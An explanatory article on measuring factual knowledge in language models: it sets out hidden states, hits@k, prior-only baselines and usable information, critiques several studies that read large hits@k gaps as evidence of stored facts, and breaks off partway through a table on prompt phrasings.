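# Can Facts Be Recovered from a Language Model's Hidden States When Its Top-One Accuracy Is Low?

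## What are hidden states, top-one accuracy and hits@k?

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that might come next. Developers train it to predict the next word or fragment throughout a huge body of text. That text includes many sentences about capitals, authors and birthplaces, and predicting them well requires getting the facts right, so the model learns many facts during training. Anyone can then prompt it for a fact by supplying the start of a sentence and looking at the prediction. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), a study of factual recall in 31 models, gives the example "The capital of Hungary is", which a model is likely to continue with "Budapest".

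A language model's top prediction is often wrong, but the model may still have the fact, because it ranks every possible continuation and the right one may be second or tenth. Researchers have found that the right one is frequently near the top. Some of them suspect that in these cases the fact is somewhere inside the network, and that a second model could extract it from the first model's internal numbers. To judge whether they are right, readers need to know what those numbers are, how the model produces a ranking from them, and how researchers score that ranking.

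### From the question to a hidden state

A language model given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" should continue with "Canberra", but it could plausibly continue with "Sydney", which is bigger and far more famous.

The model first cuts the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments. This text has five tokens: "The", "capital", "of", "Australia", "is". Each token has a number in the model's vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up a row in a large table. The row is the token's starting vector (a list of numbers, often thousands of them). In the simplest design, described in Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2025), the model also adds a vector for the token's position in the text.

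The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and in a transformer each layer makes two additions to each token's vector. An attention step brings in information from the vectors of other tokens. A feedforward step then transforms each vector by itself, without regard to its neighbors. Leaving out some rescaling, the rule is:

new vector = old vector + attention output + feedforward output

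*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describes attention as mainly moving information between positions, while the feedforward steps often retrieve facts. In the Australia prompt, roughly, the vector for "Australia" might take in the earlier word "capital", some feedforward steps might add something related to Canberra, and attention might carry this to "is", though real models can be much messier.

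A token's hidden state at a given layer is the vector it has after that layer. Every token has one at every layer, so *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) labels each with two indices, a position and a layer. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers and hidden states of 16,384 numbers each, so our five-token prompt produces 630 hidden states, or about ten million numbers.

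The choice of hidden states matters because, in a model that works from left to right, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. "Capital" comes before "Australia", so its hidden states contain nothing about Australia at any layer. Only the states for "Australia" and "is" could hold the answer.

### From the hidden state to an answer

The model predicts the next token directly from one vector, the hidden state of the last token ("is") at the last layer. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one column for each token in the vocabulary (about 128,000 in Llama 3.1). The result is one score per token, called a logit. A token gets a high logit when its column points in roughly the same direction as the hidden state.

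A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total, so for token *j* with logit *u*ⱼ:

*p*ⱼ = exp(*u*ⱼ) / sum of exp(*u*) over the whole vocabulary

The order stays the same, which means that ranking tokens by logit and ranking them by probability give the same list. For the Australia prompt the top of the list might look like this (the numbers are invented):

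| Rank | Token | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sydney | 14.0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | Melbourne | 13.2 | 0.18 |
| 3 | Canberra | 12.9 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Perth | 11.5 | 0.03 |
| 5 | Brisbane | 11.1 | 0.02 |

All the other tokens in the vocabulary share the remaining quarter or so of the probability.

The simplest rule for choosing a model's output is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Under that rule the model answers "Sydney" every time, and the text doesn't show that Canberra ranked third. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out that systems in practical use mostly sample instead, drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. With the numbers above, a sampling model would write "Canberra" roughly one time in eight.

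Most answers are longer than one token. Asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a model first produces "Charles", adds it to the text, runs again, and produces "Darwin". A ranking of single tokens is therefore a ranking of ways to begin an answer, and "Charles" in first place could also be the start of "Charles Dickens". The first token is still informative, though. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave trivia questions to Llama-3.1 8B and measured how widely the model spread its probability at each token of its answer. The spread at the first token separated right answers from wrong ones nearly as well as the average over the whole answer did, while the second and third tokens were much less informative. Only about a tenth of the English questions in their study had one-token answers.

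### Top-one accuracy and hits@k

Top-one accuracy, also written hits@1, is the share of questions on which the correct answer ranks first. Hits@k loosens this to the share on which the correct answer is anywhere among the k highest-ranked:

hits@k = (questions with the correct answer in the top k) / (all questions)

Here are ten questions of the same form as the Australia one, again with invented ranks:

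| Country | Correct answer | Rank of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Ottawa | 1 |
| New Zealand | Wellington | 1 |
| Brazil | Brasília | 2 |
| Switzerland | Bern | 2 |
| Australia | Canberra | 3 |
| Turkey | Ankara | 3 |
| Nigeria | Abuja | 4 |
| Morocco | Rabat | 5 |
| Myanmar | Naypyidaw | 12 |
| Tanzania | Dodoma | 40 |

Two of the ten correct answers rank first, so hits@1 is 20 percent. Six are in the top three, so hits@3 is 60 percent, and eight are in the top five, so hits@5 is 80 percent. Myanmar counts as a miss until k reaches 12, and Tanzania until k reaches 40.

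Hits@k never falls as k grows. If k equals the vocabulary size, even a model with random weights scores 100 percent on one-token answers. So a hits@k score is hard to interpret without knowing k and the number of candidates ranked. A hits@5 of 80 percent means the correct answer is among the top five candidates for 80 percent of questions, but it doesn't identify which of the five is correct.

Real models can show gaps as wide as the one in this toy example. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, tested Llama-3-8B on questions from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia, and got 17.2 percent for hits@1 and 57.9 percent for hits@5. In one of their examples, which is similar to ours, a model names Seattle as the capital of Washington state while giving Olympia a high score. However, they counted a token as correct if it shared three consecutive characters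 with the right answer. Accidental matches are more likely in a longer list, so they may explain some of the rise from hits@1 to hits@5.

### What a fact is, and where it might be

Researchers testing models on facts usually write each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Australia, capital, Canberra). The question gives the subject and relation, and the model must give the object. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) chose this format in *Inside-Out* because it makes answers easier to grade and helps exclude questions that are ambiguous or easy to guess. The format works best when only one object is correct. Kenya, for example, has diplomatic relations with many countries, so a test that accepts only Uganda will mark other correct answers as wrong.

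Such a triple might be present in the model's weights, in a hidden state, or in the output. The weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are the same for every prompt. Hidden states exist only while the model is processing a prompt, and they differ between prompts. The output is the final list of probabilities and the token that the decoding rule picks from it.

A language model can store a fact in its weights and still fail to produce it, which is called a recall failure. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that leading models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 have encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts in its test, but fail to recall 26 to 34 percent of them when they answer directly.

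A fact can also be stored in the weights but missing from the hidden states. The hidden states may contain nothing about Canberra while the model processes a sentence about Dante, and even on the Australia prompt the model may fail to retrieve the fact. A method that reads the hidden states of one run can only recover what the model retrieved during that run.

Hidden states can also contain a fact or falsehood that came from the prompt and was never stored in the weights. The experiments in *Memory vs. Context?* create this situation on purpose, for instance by telling the model that London is the capital of Poland and then asking for Poland's capital. The more often the subject appears in the training data, the more likely the model is to give the memorized answer instead of the one in the prompt. A test of stored knowledge therefore has to keep the answer out of the prompt.

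*MicroLens* (2026) demonstrates another gap, between the hidden states and the output. It tested Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, on prompts that take two steps to answer, such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The study examined the middle layers with "lenses", methods that turn a hidden state into a ranking of tokens. The simplest lens multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding matrix as though it came from the last layer. At the final token, "is", the US state (Texas in the example) usually became readable before its capital (Austin), at around layer 23 of 34 versus layer 27.

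The study tested whether the model was using that "Texas" by swapping in a different state. Swapping at the token "Dallas", at an early enough layer, changed the answer to the other state's capital. The answer stayed Austin when the swap was at "is", at layer 25, so the "Texas" that a lens could find there did not affect the model's output.

### Reading hidden states, and the 2019 test behind the question

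A lens needs little or no training, but most other methods require it. A probe is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from a language model's hidden states without changing the language model's weights. A reader is any model that takes another model's hidden states as input, whether it is a linear probe or a full language model. A downstream model is a reader that uses what it extracts, for example to answer a user's question.

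The idea that such a model's lower-ranked answers might be useful dates to 2019, when *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues) proposed querying a language model for facts as one would a database. The paper's test, LAMA ("language model analysis"), turned triples into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate tokens for the blank. It included only facts with one-token answers. The paper measured precision at k, which is 1 for a fact if the right token is in the top k and 0 if it isn't. The average over all facts is the same as hits@k.

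The best model in the test was BERT-large, which Google researchers had released the year before. It has 340 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards, and it fills blanks using the words on both sides instead of writing from left to right. On the largest set, about 34,000 facts covering 41 relations, it ranked the right answer first 32.3 percent of the time. The figure was 74.5 percent for relations that pair one subject with one object, such as "capital of", and 24.3 percent for relations that link many subjects to many objects. The right answer was in BERT's top ten about 60 percent of the time and in its top 100 about 80 percent of the time.

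Correct answers with very different probabilities can all rank near the top, as examples from Petroni and colleagues show. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT-large ranked Rome first and the correct answer, Florence, second, with nearly equal probabilities of around 17 percent. For the namesake of Hamburg Airport, it ranked the correct answer, Hamburg, fourth, with a probability of about 0.06 percent. The three names above it, Hess, Hermann and Schmidt, were hardly more likely. Both questions count as successes at k = 5 because the correct answer is among the top five.

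In discussing these results, Petroni and colleagues remarked that a downstream model could learn to use the knowledge in a language model's output representations even if the right answer was not ranked first, as long as it ranked high enough. They did not build such a model, and their evidence was the curve of precision against k. Much larger models have since replaced BERT, but the same question applies to them: if the right answer is often ranked third or tenth, could a downstream model recover it from the hidden states?

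## What does low top-one accuracy with high hits@k imply about extraction?

Suppose a model has a hits@1 of 20 percent and a hits@5 of 60 percent. On 40 percent of the questions, it ranks a wrong answer first and the right one second to fifth. Petroni and colleagues suggested that a downstream model could use these lower-ranked correct answers, but the two scores alone do little to guarantee that it could.

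### What a reader can do with the list

The first step of the argument is sound. The logits are the final hidden state multiplied by the unembedding matrix, so a reader with both can compute the logits and sort them to get the same ranking. A reader without the matrix would have to learn it from examples, but the multiplication is linear, and linear functions are among the easiest to learn. So if Canberra ranks third, a reader of the final hidden state can find that out.

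Finding out that Canberra is correct is another matter. Take a reader that rebuilds the top five and has to pick one. It can't be right when the correct answer is missing from the list, so its accuracy is at most hits@5, or 60 percent. At the other end, two rules require no knowledge at all. Always picking the first answer gives 20 percent. Picking one of the five at random gives 60/5 = 12 percent. The best reader of this kind therefore falls somewhere in this range:

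larger of (hits@1, hits@k / k) ≤ accuracy ≤ hits@k

For our model the range is 20 to 60 percent, and the model achieves 20 percent with no reader. If the model tends to put a filler word first, guessing among the other four candidates does slightly better than guessing among all five. The Llama-3-8B scores from Tao and colleagues, 17.2 and 57.9 percent, likewise guarantee only 17.2 percent.

A reader that picks from a model's top k answers may do no better than top-one accuracy, or it may reach hits@k. If the correct answer is first on 20 percent of questions and second, third, fourth and fifth on 10 percent each, and nothing in the lists or their scores distinguishes these cases, no reader of the lists can beat 20 percent. But if the errors follow a pattern, a reader can learn it. Some of the mistakes printed by Petroni and colleagues do follow a pattern. BERT-large completed "English bulldog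 is a subclass of" with "dogs", and ranked the expected "dog" third. Asked where a Philippine television show was created, it ranked Manila just above the Philippines. A reader trained on other questions of the same kinds could learn that the expected answers are singular nouns and countries, and it would fix both errors without needing any facts about bulldogs or the show.

Such a rule doesn't help with the composer Conti, because BERT-large gave Rome and Florence nearly equal probabilities and both are Italian cities. A reader needs more information about Conti to choose Florence, and Florence's high rank doesn't show that the hidden state contains any.

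### How much a list narrows the search

Another way to judge a list is to measure the information in it. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, and identifying one of *N* equally likely options takes log₂ *N* bits. Identifying one token in a vocabulary of 128,000 therefore takes about 17 bits. If the correct token is certain to be in the top 100, identifying it takes only 6.6 more bits, so the list provides more than 10 of the 17.

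This count overstates how much the list narrows the search, because it treats all 128,000 tokens as plausible answers, including punctuation marks and word fragments. If the question asks for a country, there are only about 200 possible answers, so the search starts at 7.6 bits. A list of 100 countries leaves 6.6 bits, which means it has supplied only one. A random list of 100 countries would include the right one half the time.

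The count also has to allow for lists that don't contain the right answer. BERT-large had the right answer in its top 100, out of about 21,000 candidates, on about 80 percent of questions. If all candidates are equally likely at first, the uncertainty is 14.4 bits. A reader can't tell whether a given list contains the answer, so it should spread a probability of 0.8 evenly over the listed tokens and 0.2 evenly over the others. That leaves 8.9 bits of uncertainty, compared with 6.6 if the list always contained the answer. The list therefore supplies about 5.5 bits, some of which only narrow down the type of word that fits the sentence.

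### The prior-only baseline

Even among answers of the right type, some are much more common than others. The prior-only baseline is the hits@k from always listing the k most common answers to that kind of question, regardless of which person or thing the question is about.

Take 100 questions about the positions of football players, with invented numbers: 35 of the players are midfielders, 30 are defenders, 25 are forwards and 10 are goalkeepers. Someone who has never heard of any of them can write "midfielder, defender, forward" every time. Here is how that compares with a language model that looks impressive by itself:

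| k | Prior-only baseline | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 38% |
| 2 | 65% | 69% |
| 3 | 90% | 94% |

The model's hits@k rises by 56 points between k = 1 and k = 3, and the baseline's rises by 55, so nearly all of the model's gain could occur without any knowledge of individual players. The baseline's list is the same for every player and contains nothing that separates a forward from a defender. A reader that picks from this list can't score above 35 percent, even though the list's hits@3 is 90 percent.

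Real tests can be nearly this lopsided. In *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021) counted the answers in the 41-relation part of the 2019 LAMA test. On average, the most common answer to a relation covered 22 percent of its questions, the top three covered 39 percent and the top five covered 48 percent. On those questions, a model scoring 20 percent at k = 1 and 60 percent at k = 5 would do 2 points worse than always guessing the most common answers at k = 1, and only 12 points better at k = 5. Cao and colleagues also built a test with the same relations in which every answer to a relation was equally frequent. The top five answers covered only 7.8 percent of the questions in that test, so a hits@5 of 60 percent would be far more impressive.

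Petroni and colleagues included a baseline of this kind for first-ranked answers. It scored 22 percent overall, compared with 32.3 percent for BERT-large. For relations that link many subjects to many objects, the two were almost level, with the baseline at 22 percent and BERT-large at 24.3 percent.

A guesser can also beat the prior-only baseline without knowing the fact, by using clues in the subject's name. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, trained a simple classifier that used only which words appeared in the name. For questions about what an organization belongs to, always giving the most common answer from the training data was right 2.2 percent of the time, while the classifier was right 59.6 percent. It had apparently learned that anything with "football" in its name is likely to belong to FIFA. Beating the prior-only baseline is therefore necessary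 but not sufficient to show knowledge of particular facts.

### When a reader can beat hits@k

Hits@k is a ceiling on accuracy only for a reader that must choose from the top-k list, as we have assumed so far. A reader of the final hidden state can use the scores of all the tokens, including Dodoma at rank 40. It could also find a pattern in the state that indicates Dodoma without giving the token "Dodoma" a high logit.

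A probe can get more information if it also reads earlier layers and other token positions. The last layer's state at the last token only has to predict the next token, so useful information the model computed earlier may be hard to read there. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes the path from the final state to the answer as a chain of steps that can lose information but cannot add any.

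Their main experiment tested logic instead of facts, but it shows how much information is lost between the hidden states and the final answer. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "YES" every time. But when a valid conclusion was compared with an invalid one, the difference between the model's logits for "YES" and "NO" was higher for the valid one 89 percent of the time. A linear probe on layer 18 got such pairs right 96 percent of the time, so the logits kept most of the information the probe could find, even though the final answers kept none. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the logits and the probe were nearly equal, at 98 and 99 percent.

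Gekhman and colleagues found questions on which a probe scored the correct answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model had failed to produce that answer in 1,000 attempts. However, the probe was given the candidate answers, and recovering an answer without them is harder.

### Why information theory doesn't settle it

Information theory can't replace this reasoning about lists. The number of bits that the hidden states carry about the correct answer is always as high as it can be, so a high number doesn't show that the fact is there.

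The standard measure is mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another for an observer with unlimited computation. A model computes its hidden states from the prompt using fixed weights. Computation can't add mutual information (the data processing inequality), so the hidden states can't carry more information about the answer than the prompt does.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard left-to-right transformers, different prompts almost surely produce different final hidden states at the last token, so the state identifies the whole prompt. A transformer's states vary so smoothly with its weights that the states for any two prompts coincide either for all weights or only for a vanishingly thin set of them. One example of weights that give the two prompts different states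 rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights have zero probability of landing in the thin set, and ordinary training doesn't move them into it. The proof assumes exact real numbers, which computers only approximate, but no two prompts had the same state in billions of comparisons on six models.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) had already concluded in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that if every sentence gets its own set of vectors, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. The same reasoning applies to capitals. "The capital of Australia is" has one correct completion, so the prompt determines the answer, and so do hidden states that are unique to that prompt. This holds whether the model answers "Canberra" or "Sydney". It holds even for an untrained network with random weights, because the proof by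 Nikolaou and colleagues also covers models before training.

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof could extend to output probabilities, so that the full set of them would also identify the prompt. Information that seems lost between a middle layer and the output has therefore usually become harder to extract, though an observer with unlimited resources could still recover it.

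### The reader that already knows the fact

A large language model used as a reader comes close to being an unlimited observer. Its weights may already encode the capital of Australia. If it can detect from the hidden states that the prompt mentioned Australia and requested a capital, it can answer "Canberra" from its own weights, even if the model being read never learned the fact.

Recovering a prompt from hidden states is feasible. The algorithm of Nikolaou and colleagues needs the states at every position in one layer. It tries tokens in the first position until one reproduces the first state, keeps that token, and moves to the second position. The prompt can in principle be recovered from the last token's state alone, but they left an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as computing the prompt efficiently, since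 the states already determine it. A reader needs only the gist of the prompt, rather than its exact wording, to answer a question about Australia.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) call information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They found that language models used to read another model's internal states often answer from their own knowledge, so a correct answer is weak evidence about the model being read.

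"Recoverable" therefore has to mean recoverable by a limited reader that doesn't already have the fact, so the measure of information has to account for the reader's limits.

### Usable information

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) proposed a measure of information that accounts for limited computation. Their first example is an intercepted message in code. By the standard measure, it carries as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text, since unlimited computation could decode it, even though it is useless to anyone who can't break the code.

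Their definition begins with a predictive family *V*, the set of prediction rules that the reader is able to use. A rule *f* takes an input *x*, such as a hidden state, and assigns a probability to each possible answer *y*. The reader's remaining uncertainty is the average surprise under the best rule in the family:

H_V(Y | X) = lowest average of −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*), over all *f* in *V*

Usable information is the drop in this uncertainty when the reader receives the input:

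I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | no input) − H_V(Y | X)

If there are 200 equally likely capitals, a reader without the hidden state has 7.6 bits of uncertainty. If the reader's best rule for reading hidden states always gives the correct capital a probability of one quarter, the uncertainty falls to 2 bits, so the state contains 5.6 bits of usable information for that reader. If *V* contains every possible rule, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

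Unlike mutual information, usable information can grow through computation, such as decoding a message. A language model can do something similar when it processes a question. The word "Australia" alone may not help a linear probe predict the capital, but a hidden state twenty layers later may help a great deal, because the model has retrieved "Canberra" by then. Usable information is much closer than mutual information to what people mean when they call a fact "present" in a hidden state.

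The measure depends on the choice of *V*, and researchers disagree about how to choose it. Pimentel and colleagues argued against using deliberately weak probes. They thought researchers should always prefer the most accurate probe because it gives the best estimate of mutual information. But for facts, that estimate is of little interest because the prompt already determines the answer. Pimentel and colleagues themselves recommended that future work focus on ease of extraction, which they thought nobody had yet defined well. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly argues that a state can contain a lot of information but little that is usable if it encodes the answer in a highly nonlinear form.

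A linear reader can still learn facts from its training examples instead of extracting them from the hidden states. There are only about 200 countries, and hidden states in large models have thousands of numbers, so a linear reader can usually fit any pairing of countries with capitals, including a false one, even on an untrained network. If its training examples include Australia and Canberra, its success on Australia isn't evidence that the hidden states encode the capital. The reader therefore has to be scored on facts that were absent from its training.

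### From "ranked high" to "extractable"

A high hits@k is evidence of knowledge about particular subjects only if it beats the prior-only baseline. To show that the facts can be extracted, researchers then need to run a reader and compare its results with those of the same reader without access to the hidden states.

*Conditional probing* (2021) compares two versions of the reader. Both receive some baseline information, but one also receives the hidden state, while the other receives a blank, such as a vector of zeros. The difference between their scores estimates how much usable information the state adds. If the reader gets 30 percent of questions right with the blank and 45 percent with the state, the state adds 15 points. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which works with numerical targets, also divides the gain by the largest possible gain. By analogy, our reader gained 15 of a possible 70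 points, or about a fifth.

The meaning of the gain depends on what information the baseline receives. If both versions receive the question in plain text, a reader that can already name the capital of Australia will answer correctly in both, so its own knowledge doesn't contribute to the gain. A gain then shows that the first model has contributed something, but that might just be the ranked list, which is available from the output probabilities. Showing that the hidden states hold more than the output requires giving both versions the output probabilities too.

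A reader can also produce correct answers that it learned from its training examples, not from the model. Zhong and colleagues tuned prompts to draw facts out of BERT, then repeated the procedure on a copy with random weights. The tuned prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by steering the network toward the most common answer in the training examples. A random network contains no facts, so a reader's score on one measures how much the reader can learn from its training examples alone.

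The cleanest test would use facts that only the first model could have learned, such as the birthplaces of invented people in its training text. The reader would train on some of these people and answer questions about the others. If it got more birthplaces right than guessing from the most common towns and the sound of the names would allow, the information must have come from the first model.

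## How much of the measured gap reflects knowledge of the fact?

Tao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) argue that language models store far more facts than they give in their answers. Their evidence is that hits@k for Llama-3-8B on DBpedia rises from 17.2 percent at k = 1 to about 90 percent at k = 100. If the model really had stored 90 percent of the facts, reading its hidden states might recover many that it fails to produce.

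### The experiment

The questions came from *Head-to-Tail*, a benchmark that Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) built by filling templates with database entries. It has 9,132 questions from DBpedia, 3,093 about films from IMDb and 3,000 about books from Goodreads. Each set is split equally among popular, less popular and obscure subjects. In DBpedia, the popular group covers 1.3 percent of the entries and the obscure group covers 83 percent.

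Tao and colleagues tested nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, all released in 2023 or 2024, with between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The prompt asked for an answer in as few words as possible, or "unsure" if the model didn't know, and gave an example of each. The researchers took the model's logits for the next token and checked whether any of the top k tokens matched the correct answer. Here are the DBpedia results for Llama-3-8B, along with its accuracy when it wrote out an answer by greedy decoding:

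| | Popular | Less popular | Obscure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of written answers | 9.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| Hits@5 | 48.3% | 42.4% | 36.9% |
| Hits@10 | 61.3% | 55.6% | 49.5% |
| Hits@50 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 76.6% |
| Hits@100 | 90.5% | 88.1% | 87.1% |

The hits@5 scores in the table come from the paper's appendix. All three are lower than the 57.9 percent in its main text, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

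Tao and colleagues reason that Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so an answer in the top 100 ranks above more than 99.9 percent of them. They also note that accuracy is half as high for obscure subjects as for popular ones, while hits@100 is only slightly lower. They conclude that the model has usually retained something about obscure subjects but has trouble expressing it. More than half of Llama-3-8B's answers on DBpedia were uninformative, such as "unsure" or an empty string, and in the examples they print, the correct answer ranked second or third.

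### How easily a token can match

Tao and colleagues needed a loose matching rule because many answers are longer than one token. But their rule requires only that a token share three consecutive characters with the answer, so it accepts many tokens that have little to do with the fact.

One DBpedia question that Sun and colleagues print asks for the sister college of Trinity College, Oxford. The answer is Churchill College, Cambridge. Under the three-character rule, the token "College" counts as a match, although it is already in the question and fits every wrong college equally well. The token "unsure" would also match the answer "New Brunswick", because both contain "uns".

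The chance of an accidental match grows quickly with the length of the list. If an unrelated token matches with probability *p*, and matches are independent, the chance of at least one match among k tokens is:

chance of a match = 1 − (1 − *p*)^k

Suppose that *p* is 1 percent. The table compares the result with Llama-3-8B's scores on popular DBpedia subjects:

| k | Chance matches if *p* = 1% | Llama-3-8B |
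|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 48.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 61.3% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 83.4% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 90.5% |

The 1 percent figure is only an illustration, but it seems plausible given the published scores. Between k = 50 and k = 100, Llama-3-8B's score rises from 83.4 to 90.5 percent, so 43 percent of the questions without a match in the first 50 tokens gained one from the next 50. A match rate of 1.1 percent per token would produce that rise. Some of those late matches may reflect knowledge, but chance could account for all of them.

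Real matches aren't independent, however. A list may contain several versions of the same word, which match or fail together, and long answers are easier to match than short ones. Both effects make the true chance score lower than the formula gives for the same average match rate. The rule can also miss correct answers, because a token of one or two characters never matches.

Such chance matches could therefore explain much of the hits@100 score but only a little of the hits@5 score. For hits@5, the bigger worry is that the model may be listing common answers of the right type, which a prior-only baseline would detect. Tao and colleagues report neither a prior-only baseline nor a chance baseline, so their scores don't show how much of either gap depends on knowledge of the particular subject.

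Several results fit the view that hits@100 mostly measures something other than knowledge of the fact. Qwen2-1.5B, the smallest model, answered only 1.2 percent of the popular DBpedia questions correctly but had a hits@100 of 75.3 percent. Llama-3-8B was about twice as accurate on popular films as on popular DBpedia subjects (20.7 versus 9.8 percent), but its hits@100 was lower for the films (69.7 versus 90.5 percent). Hits@100 also drops only slightly for obscure subjects, and a simpler explanation than hidden knowledge is that accidental matches and guesses at common answers should be about as frequent for obscure subjects as for famous ones.

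### What the model answers when it can't say "unsure"

Tao and colleagues also tested whether they could turn high-ranked tokens into correct answers. Their method, SkipUnsure, goes down the ranked list and discards each token that starts with "uns", is empty, has fewer than three characters or is a stop word such as "the". It adds the first remaining token to the prompt and lets the model finish the answer from there. These are the results for popular DBpedia subjects:

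| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the filter | Hits@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 9.8% | 13.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 11.2% | 23.0% | 92.1% |

The filter doubled the larger model's accuracy, so the option of saying "unsure" had been suppressing some correct answers. Results from Sun and colleagues also suggest this. On their DBpedia questions, Llama 2 70B declined to answer about two-thirds of the time and got 7.5 percent right, while the older and smaller LLaMA 33B almost never declined and got 19 percent right. Some of these extra correct answers may be lucky guesses, though, because a model that has to answer will sometimes be right by naming something common.

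Even so, the filter closed only about 5 percent of the gap between accuracy and hits@100 for Llama-3-8B and about 15 percent for Llama-3-70B. On obscure films, it raised the larger model's accuracy from 4.3 to 4.9 percent, while hits@100 was 49.1 percent.

Another method might recover more correct answers than SkipUnsure did. SkipUnsure always follows the highest-ranked token that passes its filter, so it can't correct a model that confidently prefers a wrong answer. It also discards correct answers that begin with a very short token. But the paper demonstrates recovery only up to the accuracy that SkipUnsure reached.

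### Ranking a first token and ranking a whole answer

A matching first token is also weaker evidence than a correct answer. Another question from Sun and colleagues asks who wrote *Choke*, published in 1996. The correct answer is Stuart Woods, but GPT-4 named Chuck Palahniuk. Suppose that a model assigns the following probabilities (the numbers are invented, and each name is treated as one token):

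| Answer | First name | Surname, given the first name | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuart Woods | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Chuck Palahniuk | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

"Stuart" ranks above "Chuck", so ranking answers by their first token puts the correct answer, "Stuart Woods", above the wrong one. But the model gives "Stuart" a high probability because many authors have that name, and it gives "Woods" a low probability after "Stuart". The full wrong answer is nine times as probable as the full correct answer.

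The choice of first token can also make a test understate a model's knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues note that greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable token at each step, can produce a wrong answer that is less probable than the right one. Suppose "New" has a probability of 0.40, shared among New York, New Orleans and New Haven, and "Boston" has 0.30. Greedy decoding starts with "New", even though Boston may be the most probable complete answer.

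The scores for Llama-3-8B suggest that the difference between matching a token and answering correctly matters in practice. Greedy decoding picks the top-ranked token, so hits@1 and accuracy would be about equal if a matching token always led to a correct answer. But hits@1 on DBpedia was 17.2 percent, while accuracy was below 10 percent in all three popularity groups.

### A top-500 cutoff

*Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* (Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych, 2025) uses an even longer list to decide what a model knows. It studies whether hidden states signal that a model is about to recall a fact correctly, which requires labeling each fact as "known" or "forgotten". It counts a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens rank in the model's top 500 than in the bottom 30 percent of the vocabulary, and as forgotten if the reverse is true. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model,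 this produced 7,380 known facts and 7,268 forgotten ones.

Tamoyan and colleagues chose these cutoffs because the two labels were reasonably balanced across several models and the probes performed well. Neither reason shows that the model has stored the facts labeled "known". If a question asks for a football player's position, a model that has learned nothing about the player could easily have every possible position in its top 500, so every such question would count as known. A probe trained on these labels might learn to detect questions with predictable answers instead of facts that the model can recall.

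### A sounder way to measure hits@k

A better measurement uses a fixed set of candidates. *BEAR* (Wiland, Ploner and Akbik, 2024) tests 7,731 facts by having the model compare complete statements, such as "The capital of Uganda is Kampala" and "The capital of Uganda is Thimphu". All the candidates are of the right type, so a model gets no credit for ranking a city above a punctuation mark. A fixed set also makes the score from random guessing easy to calculate. Hits@5 would be 2.5 percent with 200 candidates, but 50 percent with ten.

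The candidates need some cleaning. Wiland and colleagues removed subjects that give away the answer, such as "Apple Watch" in a question about who makes it, and chose relations with only one correct answer. Where several answers are correct, researchers can follow Petroni and colleagues and remove the other known correct answers before ranking the one they are testing.

The next step is to score each candidate as a whole by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. This removes the need for a three-character rule and makes it possible to test answers that span several tokens. Wiland and colleagues found that RoBERTa splits 88 percent of the names of UN member states this way. Different names for the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City", should all count as correct. Gekhman and colleagues are stricter and count a fact as fully known only if every correct form of the answer outscores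 every plausible wrong answer.

Researchers should then repeat the test with several phrasings, because the wording of a question can change the score enormously. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, wrote 100 templates for each of 41 relations and tried them on Llama-3-8B:

| How the test treats the phrasings | No examples in the prompt | Four examples in the prompt |
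|---|---|---|
| Average over all phrasings | 34% | 73% |
| Best phrasing for each relation | 71% | 77% |
| Correct if any phrasing works | 88% | 86% |

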